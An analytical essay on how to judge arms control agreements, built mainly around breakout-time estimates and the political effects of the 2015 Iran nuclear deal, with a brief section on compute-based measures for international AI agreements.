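# How to judge arms control agreements: capability measures, political effects and AI agreements

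## What arms agreements are for and what it means to judge one

Arms control is cooperation between states, often hostile ones, over the weapons they hold or could build. It usually takes the form of a treaty with limits and inspections, but states have also used informal and unilateral steps. People disagree about how to judge these agreements. Some look at capability, meaning what an agreement leaves the parties able to do, such as how many missiles they can launch, how much uranium they can enrich, and how many months they would need to build a bomb. Others look at whether an agreement changes politics, including what governments want, how rivals deal with each other, and which factions and institutions gain strength at home.

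The disagreement became public over the nuclear agreement that Iran concluded in July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015) or JCPOA. Supporters and critics both judged the deal by breakout time, the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one nuclear weapon, but they disagreed about how long it would be and whether that was enough. According to the White House, the deal would lengthen Iran's breakout time from two or three months to at least a year, and keep it there for the first decade. Kelsey Davenport, in the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020), recalls opponents who attacked the deal for achieving "only" twelve months. In March 2015, during the negotiations, the Israeli prime minister Benjamin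 Netanyahu told the US Congress that Iran's breakout time would be very short, about a year by the American estimate and less by the Israeli one. Satloff, in *Netanyahu Speech Reveals U.S.-Israel Gaps on Iran and the Middle East*, took that sentence as a hint of a coming fight between the two countries' intelligence services. Alan Kuperman of the University of Texas estimated the breakout time at about three months. Graham Allison and Gary Samore, replying in the Belfer Center's *The Iran Op-Ed's Fatal Flaw*, called his claim false and defended the twelve-month estimate.

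A third group thought it was the wrong measure, but for different reasons. Paul Pillar, writing a year before the deal, called breakout a "badly flawed standard". He argued in *Breakout, Shmeakout* that the parties to any agreement promise not to do things they remain capable of doing, so their motives matter more than their capabilities. Acton (2014), in *Who Cares about an Iranian Nuclear Breakout?*, worried about a "sneak-out", a rush to build a bomb at a secret site. His objection is about which capability to measure, so someone could accept it without caring about politics.

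Breakout time is the time needed to produce enough material for a bomb, though people often mistake it for the time needed to build one. "Enough" conventionally means what the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, calls a significant quantity. For highly enriched uranium, this is an amount containing 25 kg of uranium-235, from which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. Iran would then still have to turn uranium gas into powder, make a metal core, assemble explosives around it and fit the result to a missile. The Crisis Group's *Missing the point on Iran's nuclear breakout time* (2015) estimated that these steps would take a further 6 to 18 months.

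### What the parties traded in 2015

Natural uranium contains less than one per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Fast-spinning cylinders called centrifuges raise that share. Power reactors typically run on fuel with a few per cent uranium-235, while weapons-grade uranium contains about 90 per cent. The main limits in the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* were therefore on how far Iran could enrich uranium, how much enriched uranium it could keep, and how many centrifuges it could run. The agreement also sets out what Iran got in return.

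| Subject | Term | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | No higher than 3.67% uranium-235 | 15 years |
| Stockpile | Under 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride gas enriched to at most 3.67%, or the equivalent | 15 years |
| Centrifuges at the Natanz plant | No more than 5,060 of the first-generation IR-1 type | 10 years |
| In return: UN sanctions | The Security Council ends the provisions of its earlier resolutions on Iran's programme | Once the IAEA verifies Iran's first steps |
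| In return: EU and US sanctions | The EU and the US lift nuclear-related restrictions on banking, oil, trade and finance | Mostly at the same point |

Iran also stood to recover an estimated 100 billion dollars in frozen oil revenue (Lebovic 2016, *Red Lines and Green Lights*). It accepted broad inspections and further restrictions on plutonium and on its underground plant at Fordow. The cap on centrifuges was to lapse five years before the caps on enrichment level and stockpile, so the White House promised a year of breakout time for only one decade.

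### Three aims, none of them a number

Thomas Schelling, an economist, and Morton Halperin, a political scientist, gave arms control its standard list of purposes in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). Larsen (2002) summarises them as making war less likely, making preparation for it less costly, and limiting its scope and violence if it comes. The list deliberately omits having fewer weapons. In a 1960 essay later reprinted in *Dædalus*, Schelling (2005) wanted to break out of the "confinement" of disarmament and explore every kind of military collaboration with a potential enemy that might reduce the danger or violence of war. Larsen points out that, on this view, two states could sensibly agree to increase some of their arms, provided the increase made a crisis less dangerous.

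The first aim shows most clearly why counting weapons is not enough. Suppose two states each have missiles that the other could destroy on the ground. In a crisis, both have a reason to fire first, even if both would rather have peace, because the side that waits may lose its missiles. In *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, Jervis identifies the two variables that concerned the early arms controllers: how much better it is to strike first than second, and how likely each side thinks war is. A missile count measures neither, and a hundred missiles on submarines that nobody can find may be safer for both sides than fifty in silos that the enemy can hit.

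People also disagree about whether a given change in the numbers is good or bad. If wars start through mutual fear of surprise attack, each side should want the other's missiles to survive. If they start because an aggressor doubts the defender's threats, the defender may be better off when the aggressor's missiles are vulnerable. Jervis concludes that any theory of arms control has to rest on a theory of what causes war, but scholars don't agree on one. One theory is that dangerous weapons cause war, which makes stability the goal of arms control. *The Purposes of Arms Control* discusses two others alongside it. If militarist interest groups cause war, the goal is disarmament. If aggressive states cause it, the goal is agreements that lock in an advantage for peaceable states. People who hold different theories can therefore judge the same treaty differently. Advocates of disarmament praised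 the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles for abolishing a whole category of weapon, though it covered only the land-based missiles of two countries. People who care about stability tend to distrust such partial measures.

Of the aims of arms control, warhead numbers relate most directly to making war less destructive, since fewer warheads should mean less damage, other things being equal. But something that limits damage can work against another aim. Missile defences can also limit damage, as Larsen notes, yet analysts of the stability school regard effective ones as dangerous because a state that fears losing its power to retaliate has a reason to shoot early.

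The naval powers that met in Washington in 1922 agreed to cut their battleship fleets. According to *Arms Control and Arms Race*, one important effect was to help them shift attention and money to aircraft carriers, which had large consequences for the later war in the Pacific. Someone who judged the agreement only by the number of battleships would have called it a success and missed this effect.

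Breakout time is a similarly indirect measure of the three aims. Schelling and Halperin had two armed superpowers in mind, and Iran had no bomb, but the first aim still applies reasonably well because other governments wanted to avoid both a nuclear-armed Iran and a war to prevent one. A longer breakout time helps if it gives those governments time to try something short of force. But the Arms Control Association warns that a fixation on breakout also creates the impression that outsiders must stop a state before it has enough material for one bomb, which can become a justification for a military strike. Focusing on breakout time can therefore increase the risk of war that the agreement is supposed to reduce.

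### Terms, compliance, capability and political effects

To ask whether an arms agreement was good is to ask at least four questions: what the parties promised (terms), whether they kept the promise (compliance), what they could still do within the rules or after abandoning them (capability), and how the agreement changed intentions, relations, domestic coalitions or institutions (political effects). A lawyer can assess the terms from the text, an inspector can check compliance on site, and an engineer can estimate capability, given some assumptions. Assessing political effects is more like a historian's work and is usually slow.

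Governments seldom separate compliance with an agreement from its effects on military capability and the risk of war. On the first anniversary of the Iran nuclear deal, the White House (2016) reported that Iran had shipped out 98 per cent of its enriched uranium and dismantled two thirds of its centrifuges, and that the IAEA had confirmed its compliance. It said that "as a result" Iran's breakout time had risen to about a year. The shipments and the inspectors' reports are good evidence of compliance, and inferring a longer breakout time from them is reasonable on engineering grounds. The White House also credited the deal with "avoiding further conflict". Inspectors could not confirm that claim, although it is the closest of the three to the purpose of arms control.

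The negotiators also had political effects in mind. In the preface to the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, they wrote that it would "mark a fundamental shift in their approach" to Iran's programme, and that carrying it out would let the six powers gradually gain confidence in Iran's peaceful purposes. Lebovic writes that some supporters also hoped that over fifteen years a growing middle class, habits of cooperation and ties with the West might reform Iran itself.

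Capability and politics can also change independently. Lebovic's best example is from the end of the Cold War, when American hawks stopped worrying about the size and shape of the Soviet missile force once Moscow accepted on-site inspections and deep cuts. They had warned about that force for years, and by his account its structure had not changed much by then. Iran is a smaller, later example. Its breakout time shortened after it began exceeding the JCPOA's limits in 2019, but the US State Department still found no sign that it had decided to build a weapon.

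### Compared with what?

Whether twelve months is long or short depends on the alternative. It is a gain of nine or ten months over the two or three that US intelligence estimated in 2015. It is a retreat from a deal with no Iranian enrichment at all, which Western governments had sought in the mid-2000s. If Iran would otherwise have kept building, the gain would exceed ten months, because the original two or three months would have shrunk. Lebovic notes that Iran went from a couple of hundred centrifuges to almost 20,000 in the dozen years before the interim deal of 2013.

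The effect of an agreement is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe the latter, and in 2015 Obama and Netanyahu made opposite forecasts of what would happen without a nuclear deal with Iran. Obama (2015) argued that there would be "no lasting constraints" on Iran's programme and a greater chance that its neighbours would start their own. Netanyahu told Congress that "we're better off without it" (USIP, *Netanyahu Speech*, 2015).

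Lebovic also harshly criticizes both camps for changing what they compared the deal with when it suited them. The Obama administration had once insisted that a bad deal was worse than no deal, then defended the final text as the only alternative to war. Some supporters claimed that UN sanctions would return in full if Iran cheated, but that other states would ignore the same sanctions if Washington rejected the deal. Critics who used to say that sanctions would not work now wanted to keep them to get a better deal, and ignored the possibility that the real alternative was no deal and no view into Iran's programme.

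Each of these comparisons depended on a guess about what Iran would do. Lebovic concludes that the public argument over technical details was largely a disguised argument about Iran's intentions. He seems right at least about the baseline, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to judge agreements by capability alone. An analyst can estimate breakout time under the agreement from its limits on machines and material. But estimating breakout time without the agreement requires judging how badly Iran wanted more centrifuges and how long other states would have kept up the pressure.

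The comparison can also show that a treaty achieved less than it seems to have. In 1991 Washington and Moscow agreed to cut their deployed strategic nuclear weapons by 30 to 40 per cent, which would have been unthinkable a decade earlier. Sceptics argue that arms control works best when it isn't needed, and that hostility between the two had already faded. If some of the cuts would have happened without the treaty, it deserves credit only for the rest, and for whatever it did to make the cuts orderly and hard to reverse.

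For the same reason, compliance makes a poor final test. Iran could have observed every limit in the JCPOA until it expired and then lawfully expanded its enrichment, since the parties had agreed that its programme would eventually be treated like that of any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Critics feared that Iran would keep the deal, collect the money, carry on with the permitted research and rush for a bomb as the limits expired. The agreement would then have failed despite full compliance. Critics often added that Iran would cheat straight away, but Lebovic observes that the two fears fit together badly, because a government in that much of a hurry is unlikely to wait fifteen years. Supporters had a similar problem. They justified the strict early limits by the risks Iran might take to get a bomb, but had to assume that Iran would later be less willing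 to take such risks to explain why those limits could safely lapse.

### Why the dispute has reached AI

People who propose international agreements on artificial intelligence now face the same choice of measure. A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers that a developer trains, or adjusts by repeated arithmetic on huge quantities of text and other data, until the model performs well. Training compute is the total amount of that arithmetic, counted in single operations, or FLOP. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would perform about 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in a hundred days at full speed. Training compute appeals to would-be negotiators because, like a centrifuge count, it depends on expensive equipment that somebody can, in principle, find and count. Some proposals would apply rules above a set amount of training compute. Others would estimate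 how long a violator would need to get from permitted systems to a defined dangerous capability, as breakout time does for nuclear weapons. The old objections apply to both measures, since neither shows what a government or company intends, or whether an agreement has changed those intentions. The compute needed for a given AI capability also falls as developers find better methods, whereas the IAEA's 25 kg figure has stayed the same for decades.

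## The case for judging by capability

People who judge arms agreements by capability argue that outsiders can know little about a rival government's intentions. Leaders can hide a plan to build a bomb, and they can adopt or drop one quickly, but installing the machines it requires takes longer. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* reports that during a rapid two-year expansion, Iran installed slightly more than 5,000 centrifuges in the year to November 2012 and another 6,000 in the year after. IAEA inspectors counted them every few months. Other governments could check that number and knew roughly how fast it could change, but they had no comparable way to measure what Iran's leaders wanted.

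A capability measure also lets people who disagree about intentions work together. Someone who thinks Iran is set on building a bomb and someone who thinks it only wants the option can use the same estimate of how long Iran would need to enrich enough uranium for one. Richard Nephew, who helped negotiate the Iran deal as a US official and wrote the Brookings article, also valued breakout timelines because they are "usefully quantitative", which makes proposals easy to compare.

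On this view, an agreement is good if other governments would catch a violator and stop it in time. The standard's main appeal is that it should work even against a government with the worst intentions. Cheating can remain possible, but a government has less reason to try it if it expects others to stop it. According to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations*, the realistic goal in 2015 was to make breakout a harder and less attractive option.

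### Caught and stopped in time

Versions of this standard predate the Iran talks. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) counted a treaty as "effectively verifiable" only if the United States and its allies could detect more than a cheat could hide, verification was good enough given the other parties' record and the harm a violation could do, and remedies were quick enough to reverse the damage. Because nobody can verify a treaty perfectly, SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, asked what scale of evasion would be militarily significant when it introduced a 1985 book on verification by Allan Krass.

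For a nuclear agreement, one answer is any evasion that yields a bomb's worth of material before others can prevent it. The test is then an inequality:

breakout time > time to detect + time to decide + time to act

The response window is the breakout time left after detection, so an agreement passes the test if governments can decide and act within that window.

In the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, Olli Heinonen, formerly the IAEA's deputy director-general for safeguards, estimated how long the agency would take to detect and act on an Iranian violation. If Iran did not try to hide the violation, he expected inspectors to notice within two weeks at worst and the agency's board to need another week or two before taking formal action. If Iran tried to conceal it, inspectors would have to rely on environmental samples. The first results would take at least two months,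 and a second round at least another month.

A longer breakout time helps most when detection is slow. Before the deal, when breakout time was two or three months, other governments would have had a month or two to respond to an open violation and might have had no time to respond to a well-concealed one. With a breakout time of twelve months, they would have about eleven months in the open case and nine in the concealed one.

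How much time states need to respond to a violation depends on how they intend to respond. Heeley and Gard (2014), in *Iran Negotiations Cannot Be Based on "Breakout" Alone*, argued that with contingency planning the United States could react in "weeks, not months". The Crisis Group saw little practical difference between six, 12 and 24 months for a country able to strike. Sanctions are much slower. Chin and Lincy (2015), in *What Does a One Year "Breakout" Really Mean?*, described the assumed sequence as detecting the violation, imposing new sanctions and, if those fail, attacking. They thought a year was too short for new sanctions to take hold, and quoted the Princeton physicist Robert Goldston, who called it "illusory" to expect sanctions to reverse a decision to build a bomb in that time. They concluded that a one-year standard depends on the threat of force, whether or not its supporters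 admit it.

A year is therefore longer than bombing requires and probably shorter than sanctions require. Chin and Lincy traced the figure to a January 2014 interview in which Gary Samore, until recently the White House coordinator on weapons of mass destruction, said a year's notice would give "more than enough time to destroy the facility". By October, Secretary of State John Kerry was presenting a year as the minimum, without mentioning force. Robert Einhorn, a former State Department adviser, wanted at least 6 to 12 months, according to Common Dreams' *US Political Breakout Demand Could Derail Iran Nuclear Talks* (2014). The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* treated Iran as having a weapons capability only once its breakout time fell to about four weeks. In *The New Red Line on Iran Will Fail*, Nephew (2019) described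 a year as a reasonable amount of time but "not necessarily the minimum".

### From uranium to months

Breakout time is the work of enriching the uranium divided by the rate at which the centrifuges can do it. Engineers measure the work in separative work units (SWU) and the rate in SWU per year. An enrichment plant splits its feed into a product with more uranium-235 and a waste stream, the tails, with less. Let F, P and T be the masses of feed, product and tails, and x the share of uranium-235 in each. SciPython's *Uranium enrichment and the separative work unit (SWU)* gives the standard formula in an equivalent form:

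SWU = P·V(x<sub>P</sub>) + T·V(x<sub>T</sub>) − F·V(x<sub>F</sub>)

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

V is the value function, which is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture gets closer to purely one or the other. The physicist Paul Dirac developed the idea in 1941. The Federation of American Scientists' *Separation Theory* explains that a useful measure of a centrifuge shouldn't depend on which gas is fed into it.

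Suppose a state wants 25 kg of uranium at 90 per cent, starts from natural uranium at 0.711 per cent, and leaves 0.3 per cent in the tails. The total mass going in must equal the total coming out, and the same holds for the uranium-235. The plant therefore needs about 5,456 kg of feed and discards about 5,431 kg of tails. The value function comes to 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed, which gives:

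25 × 1.758 + 5,431 × 5.771 − 5,456 × 4.869 ≈ 4,820 SWU

The Critical Threats Project (2012) estimated that Iran's first-generation centrifuges had demonstrated an efficiency of roughly 0.9 SWU per machine per year. At that rate, the 5,060 machines the JCPOA allowed would do about 4,550 SWU a year. They would need just under 13 months to produce slightly less than a significant quantity of uranium, and about 14 months to produce the full quantity, about 27.8 kg enriched to 90 per cent.

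### Why the starting stock matters so much

The time falls sharply if the state already has partly enriched uranium. These figures are based on the same product, tails and machines, and on the assumption that the state has enough of each starting material and can rearrange its centrifuges instantly.

| Starting material | Work remaining | Share of the work already done | Time remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
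| Natural uranium | 4,820 SWU | None | Just under 13 months |
| 3.67% uranium-235 | 1,725 SWU | 64% | 4.5 months |
| 20% uranium-235 | 460 SWU | 90% | About 5 weeks |
| 60% uranium-235 | 115 SWU | 98% | About 9 days |

Uranium enriched to 20 per cent uranium-235 is already nine tenths of the way to 90 per cent, because enrichment consists mostly of removing the other isotope, uranium-238. In 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about seven are uranium-235. If none of those seven are lost, enriching to 3.67 per cent leaves about 190 atoms in all, so the plant has already removed some 800. At 20 per cent, 35 atoms are left, and at 60 per cent about 12. Going from 60 to 90 per cent means removing only four more.

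In *Iran's Stockpile of Highly Enriched Uranium*, Goldston (2026) applied the same reasoning to the 440.9 kg of 60 per cent uranium that Iran held before the attacks of June 2025. Producing it had taken about 55,330 SWU, and raising all of it to 90 per cent would take only 564 more. By his count, the resulting uranium would be enough for nine weapons, at about 63 SWU each. This is little more than half the figure in the table, because his numbers imply waste that still contains far more uranium-235. The Federation of American Scientists' *Calculating Output of the New Iranian Uranium Enrichment Plant* explains that a state can save time by wasting more uranium.

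The JCPOA's limits on enrichment level and stockpile accounted for much of the increase in breakout time, though supporters and critics talked mostly about centrifuges. If Iran had kept enough 20 per cent enriched uranium for a bomb, the cap of 5,060 centrifuges would have lengthened breakout time by only weeks.

### What the official year added to this sketch

The example's 13 months is close to the White House's year partly by luck, because the example leaves out the stock that Iran could keep. The permitted 300 kg of low-enriched gas contains about 203 kg of uranium and represents about 940 SWU of work already done. Counting that work, Iran would need between 11 and 12 months to produce a full significant quantity. It could shorten this by reinstalling stored centrifuges, but it would lose time rearranging its cascades (the linked groups in which centrifuges run) to reach higher enrichment.

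*Coming Up Short*, from the newsletter Strategic Simplicity, works through these steps in what its author calls a "cartoon model". Iran starts with a capacity of 5,000 SWU a year and 300 kg of uranium at 3.67 per cent, then installs two more cascades of about 170 centrifuges every month. By the end of the seventh month, it has the 1,000 kg of 3.67 per cent uranium it needs. Enriching that to 90 per cent takes just under two more months, or nine in total. Allowing time to reconfigure the cascades brings the estimate closer to a year, though the author admits to some "hand-waving" about how much time to allow.

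Official analysts also had to judge how many centrifuges would break and how much material Iran would waste, according to the Arms Control Association. They had better evidence on how the first-generation machines performed, because the United States reportedly had its own cascade to test its assumptions on.

Outsiders disagreed even about that performance. Heinonen gave a range of 0.75 to 1 SWU a year, and Nephew thought 1 was reasonable. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* used 0.79 but still got twelve months for 5,060 machines, because it assumed that a bomb needed less uranium, which would take only about 4,000 SWU to enrich. Heinonen's figures, about 5,000 SWU and 1 SWU per machine, also give about twelve months. But combining the smaller amount of work with the better machine gives nine and a half months, and combining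 the larger amount with the weaker machine gives fifteen. Analysts who all arrive at a year may be making different errors that cancel out.

### Three months or twelve?

In the Belfer Center's *Misleading Spin on Centrifuges* (2015), Alan Kuperman tested the official estimate of Iran's breakout time. He accepted that the administration's assumptions led to about a year, then replaced three of them.

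He lowered the estimate of weapons-grade uranium needed for one bomb from 27 kg to 13 kg, citing a study by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group. This halved the estimated time from twelve months to six. He then assumed that Iran would turn a sixth of its uranium enriched to nearly 20 per cent back into gas, which shortened the time to four months. He subtracted another month because Iran could begin by reinstalling 1,000 stored centrifuges of a more efficient type.

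Kuperman's assumption about the 20 per cent stock was the weakest. In early July, before the parties published the final text, Graham Allison and Gary Samore replied in their Belfer Center article that Iran would have to dilute such material or send it abroad. Kuperman answered that Iran had refused to do so. Nephew later reported in Brookings' *Based on breakout timelines, the world is better off* that the final text limited Iran to 300 kg of uranium enriched to 3.67 per cent "in any form". Without the 20 per cent stock, Kuperman's other two changes still reduce the one-year breakout time to about five months.

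Kuperman had a better case on stored centrifuges. Allison and Samore wrote that reassembling them would take weeks or months and that inspectors would notice at once. But Kuperman was describing an open dash, in which Iran wouldn't care whether inspectors noticed. Gary Gambill, writing for the Foreign Policy Research Institute in February 2015, also pointed out that North Korea had reversed similar disabling measures faster than expected, and that analysts at the Institute for Science and International Security could not think of any that would take more than six months to undo. Nephew replied that the administration had allowed for the time needed to install and balance the machines, and that Iran had not installed 13,000 centrifuges even in its two years of rapid expansion. On Kuperman's own figures, though, this dispute changes the estimated breakout time by only about a month.

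The amount of uranium per weapon matters much more. Kuperman was right that the significant quantity isn't a physical minimum, and Nephew called this his "most salient argument". Nephew, like Allison and Samore, thought a country building its first bomb would want a margin of safety. Kuperman replied that after three months the world could no longer rule out an Iranian bomb, even if Iran was bluffing. Both positions are reasonable, but Nephew was considering how much uranium a cautious Iran would probably want, while Kuperman was considering how little might be enough. This seemingly technical input therefore includes a guess about how much risk Iran's leaders would take.

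Kuperman went further and concluded that the deal "would buy very little improvement". That doesn't follow from his figures, because he compared his own estimate of three months under the deal with the administration's estimate of two or three months without it. If a bomb needs half as much uranium, as he assumed, the administration's estimate also halves. Heinonen calculated that Iran could already cut its breakout time to four to six weeks by switching on its idle first-generation machines. Kuperman's assumption would reduce that to two or three weeks. If the same assumption is used with and without the deal, the deal still made breakout time several times longer.

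Breakout time also depends on what Iran's engineers have learned from running centrifuges, and a treaty can't remove that knowledge as it can machines and material. In February 2022, JINSA (2022), a Washington group that works on Israeli and American security, estimated that restoring the JCPOA's limits would give a breakout time of only 6.5 months, because Iran could reinstall better centrifuges from storage. State Department officials also expected less than a year, which the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) attributes to experience with more sophisticated machines. Strategic Simplicity's model gives only six or seven months even if Iran starts with no installed centrifuges or enriched uranium, provided it has enough advanced machines it can install quickly.

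### Would anyone use the time?

Gambill's main objection would stand even if everyone agreed on the number. Extra time helps only if governments are willing to use it, and he doubted that they would use it well. The United States or Israel would need no more than a few weeks to bomb Iran's enrichment plants. People who wanted more time hoped to settle the crisis by diplomacy, but he saw no reason to expect Iran's leaders to reconsider in the middle of a sprint for a bomb.

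Gambill suggested that a short breakout time might even deter Iran better. Iran's leaders might never start a breakout if they believed Washington's only option was a prompt attack, but they might take the chance if they expected months of deliberation and offers. The time to decide in the inequality isn't fixed, and governments with a longer window may take longer to decide.

Gambill's doubts about the response to violations have some support. In a paper for the Deep Cuts Commission, a group of arms control specialists, Ifft judged that effective response is probably the weakest part of verification regimes, citing North Korea, Iraq and Iran. Gambill's argument about deterrence is much weaker. He poses it as a question and offers no case in which a shorter breakout time prevented a dash for a bomb. The argument also applies only to violations that everyone can see. If Iran hid its work and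 inspectors needed three months to confirm it, a short breakout time would either leave too little time to attack after confirmation or push leaders to attack before they had the evidence.

His objection does show that capability analysis relies on political judgment. An engineer can estimate how long Iran needs, but even analysts who avoid judging Iran's intentions have to estimate how long Washington and its allies would spend arguing.

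### Capability together with monitoring and force

Nephew defended breakout time as a measure but doubted the scenario behind it. In his first Brookings article he called it "the metric of merit in today's debate", but wrote that Iran would have to be "mad enough" to risk military strikes for a single bomb. A state with one crude weapon invites attack and has nothing left to retaliate with. In July he added that reasonable people could disagree about whether this risk was realistic enough to base a policy on, and that breakout was "not the sole measure of a deal".

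His defence rests on comparing the proposed deal with the existing programme. Under the deal, Iran would have less than 30 per cent of its installed centrifuges and 3 per cent of its enriched uranium, and he thought it laughable to call that more dangerous. Breakout time is best used for comparisons like this. Uncertainty about machines and bomb sizes makes any single figure doubtful, but most of it affects both sides of a comparison, so the measure ranks two proposals more reliably than it predicts how many months Iran would need.

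Even when used only to rank options, a breakout estimate can favour the worse one, as in an example from Nephew's reply to Kuperman. Kuperman wanted Iran to destroy its spare first-generation centrifuges, which would lengthen breakout time. Nephew called this "the worst thing that we could do" because Iran would then demand factories to replace machines that wore out, and their legitimate production would make it harder for inspectors and intelligence agencies to spot parts for a secret plant. The breakout estimate would improve, but a hidden programme would take longer to detect.

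Heeley and Gard concluded that governments should judge Iran's capability together with two things that breakout time leaves out: the monitoring of Iran's programme and the US military's ability to respond. Their final standard, whether a deal advances US security, is too vague to settle a dispute between people who disagree about whether it does.

Judging by capability also helps to distinguish agreements that have the same breakout time. A limit of 6,000 centrifuges and 500 kg of low-enriched uranium gives Iran about a year, according to calculations that Gambill cites. A limit of fewer centrifuges and more uranium could give the same year. With many centrifuges and little uranium, Iran has to keep giving up or converting what it produces. It could fake an accident or a shipping delay and let the stock grow, which Gambill calls a "creepout". A Belfer Center brief estimated that, at around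 100 kg of extra low-enriched uranium a month, Iran's breakout time would fall to half a year within a few months, without any new centrifuges. With few centrifuges and more uranium, Iran would have to install more centrifuges to shorten its breakout time, which is harder to pass off as an accident. Location matters too. Gambill expected air strikes to stop a dash at Natanz, but the Fordow plant was deep enough underground that its centrifuges might keep spinning through an attack.

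As Acton objected, breakout time also leaves out secret sites, which US intelligence thought Iran would be more likely to use if it decided to build a bomb. Heinonen pointed out that the Soviet centrifuge programme went undetected for years despite great intelligence efforts, and that inspectors were slow to discover the Iraqi and Libyan programmes. The inequality therefore has to hold separately for every route to a bomb. An open dash at Natanz would be detected in days or weeks, and the number of centrifuges would largely decide the result. Detecting a secret plant may take longer than all the other steps combined, and access to undeclared sites matters more in that case than another month of breakout time at a declared one.

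Nephew gave a further reason for caution in 2019, when the Trump administration began to treat any fall in breakout time below a year as unacceptable. Such a threat works only if Iran knows when it is about to cross the limit. Since every estimate of breakout time depends on assumptions about machines and material, he thought Tehran and Washington were unlikely to agree on where the limit was.

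## The case for judging by political and institutional change

Every country has a breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough material for a bomb, as Kelsey Davenport pointed out in her brief for the Arms Control Association. Germany, Japan and the Netherlands all enrich uranium, yet other governments rarely ask how long their breakout times are, because these countries have decided against having a bomb. People who judge an arms agreement by its political effects start from that decision. They reason that an agreement does most good by strengthening whatever keeps a state from building a weapon it could build.

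Davenport's central claim is that breakout time measures capacity, not intent. In 2007 US intelligence agencies concluded that Iran had the technical competence to build a bomb but had not decided to. In 2016 James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, still saw no "insurmountable technical barriers" to an Iranian bomb and no sign that Iran intended to build one. If he was right, limits on centrifuges could delay a bomb, but in the long run only Iran's choice could prevent one. Clapper had testified in 2012 that Iran made its nuclear decisions by weighing costs and benefits, which gave outsiders a chance to influence them. Davenport therefore wanted to combine the JCPOA's limits with talks on regional security and investment in Iran's economy.

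Pillar went further, writing that even an army that surrenders gives up resistance it could have continued with further losses. He thought a good agreement leaves each side with stronger reasons to keep it than to break it. He expected Iran to have such reasons, because rushing to build a bomb would bring harsher sanctions and probably an attack, and would produce only one or a few weapons that would be useless against countries with far larger arsenals.

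His argument amounts to a comparison. A government has reason to keep an agreement when

S > p × W − q × C

where S is what it gains by staying in, W is what the weapon would be worth to it, p is its chance of completing the weapon, C is the cost of punishment and q is the chance of suffering it. Pillar thought that for Iran W was small, while S, q and C were large.

Breakout time also affects this comparison. The longer a dash for a bomb takes, the more likely others are to stop it (a lower p) and punish it (a higher q). Pillar called breakout time "immaterial" because inspectors would detect cheating at once and other countries could respond within a couple of weeks. That holds only if breakout takes comfortably longer than the response, so he assumed a minimum breakout time without saying so. He also had to guess how much Iran's leaders valued a bomb, which can change. Davenport warned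 that a military strike might lead Tehran to seek nuclear weapons to deter the next one.

People who judge arms control agreements by their political effects can still take weapons into account. Allison, Carnesale and Nye (1986) wrote in *The Owls' Agenda for Avoiding Nuclear War* that the first question about any increase or reduction in nuclear arms is how it would affect the probability of nuclear war. They thought it even more important to ask what else affects that probability.

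### What could change, and how anyone would know

The most direct way to influence a decision is to change the incentives. Sanctions relief gives a government income that it would lose by cheating. In an April 2015 interview with NPR, Obama argued that trade and foreign investment would make it harder for Iran to defy international norms. His interviewer, Steve Inskeep, added that Iranian business people would not want sanctions to return. If an agreement works this way, a state's restraint should rise and fall with the benefits it receives. Iran's later conduct fits that pattern. It began exceeding the deal's limits in 2019, after the United States had left and reimposed sanctions. It told the IAEA about its breaches in advance and said it would return to compliance if relief resumed.

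Restraint of this kind lasts only as long as the benefits do, and the benefits can also weaken enforcement. Inskeep pointed out that American and European companies would be making money in Iran too, and would be reluctant to see sanctions return. Obama replied that governments had faced the same reluctance when they first imposed sanctions, and that negotiators were designing the new arrangement so that no single country on the Security Council could veto the return of sanctions. Governments would still have to persuade their own companies to leave.

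An agreement may also change who makes the decision. Hassan Rouhani won Iran's presidency in 2013 on a promise to resolve the nuclear dispute and end the country's isolation. Obama told NPR that if moderates like Rouhani could show they had delivered for their people, this would presumably strengthen them against the hard-liners. *Iran's Nuclear Chess* (Litwak 2015) describes the same contest from the position of Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, who had to weigh the economic benefits of a deal against the danger of alienating the Revolutionary Guard, on which the regime's survival depended.

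A victory for moderates at the next election would be weak evidence that the deal had changed this balance, because voters have many reasons for their choices. Stronger evidence would be moderates using the deal's results to win an argument outside the nuclear field, such as one over the Guard's budget or aid to the Lebanese militia Hezbollah. The deal could also hurt the moderates, who had staked their reputation on it and would take the blame if the promised prosperity didn't arrive.

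Leaders who have suffered politically for an agreement may become attached to it. According to Miller's *Politics over Promise* (1984), Soviet officials privately told the Carter administration that Leonid Brezhnev had "spilled political blood" to get the Vladivostok accord on strategic arms and could not easily depart from it. But the officials were resisting a new American proposal at the time, which gave them an obvious motive to say they could not compromise. A record of the Soviet leadership's internal debate would be better evidence.

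Inspections bring officials from hostile states into regular contact and give inspectors a recognised right to ask questions. This contact is working when inspectors and their hosts can settle an ambiguous finding through routine procedure, or keep talking while their governments quarrel over something else. But governments may accept inspectors because they already value the agreement. The reference work American Foreign Relations compares inspections under the Antarctic Treaty and the 1987 missile treaty with those in Germany after the First World War and in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Members of the two treaties saw mutual advantages in them, while the German and Iraqi governments thought the terms unfair and the inspectors intrusive. In these cases, inspectors seem to have had the most cooperation where governments were least hostile to begin with.

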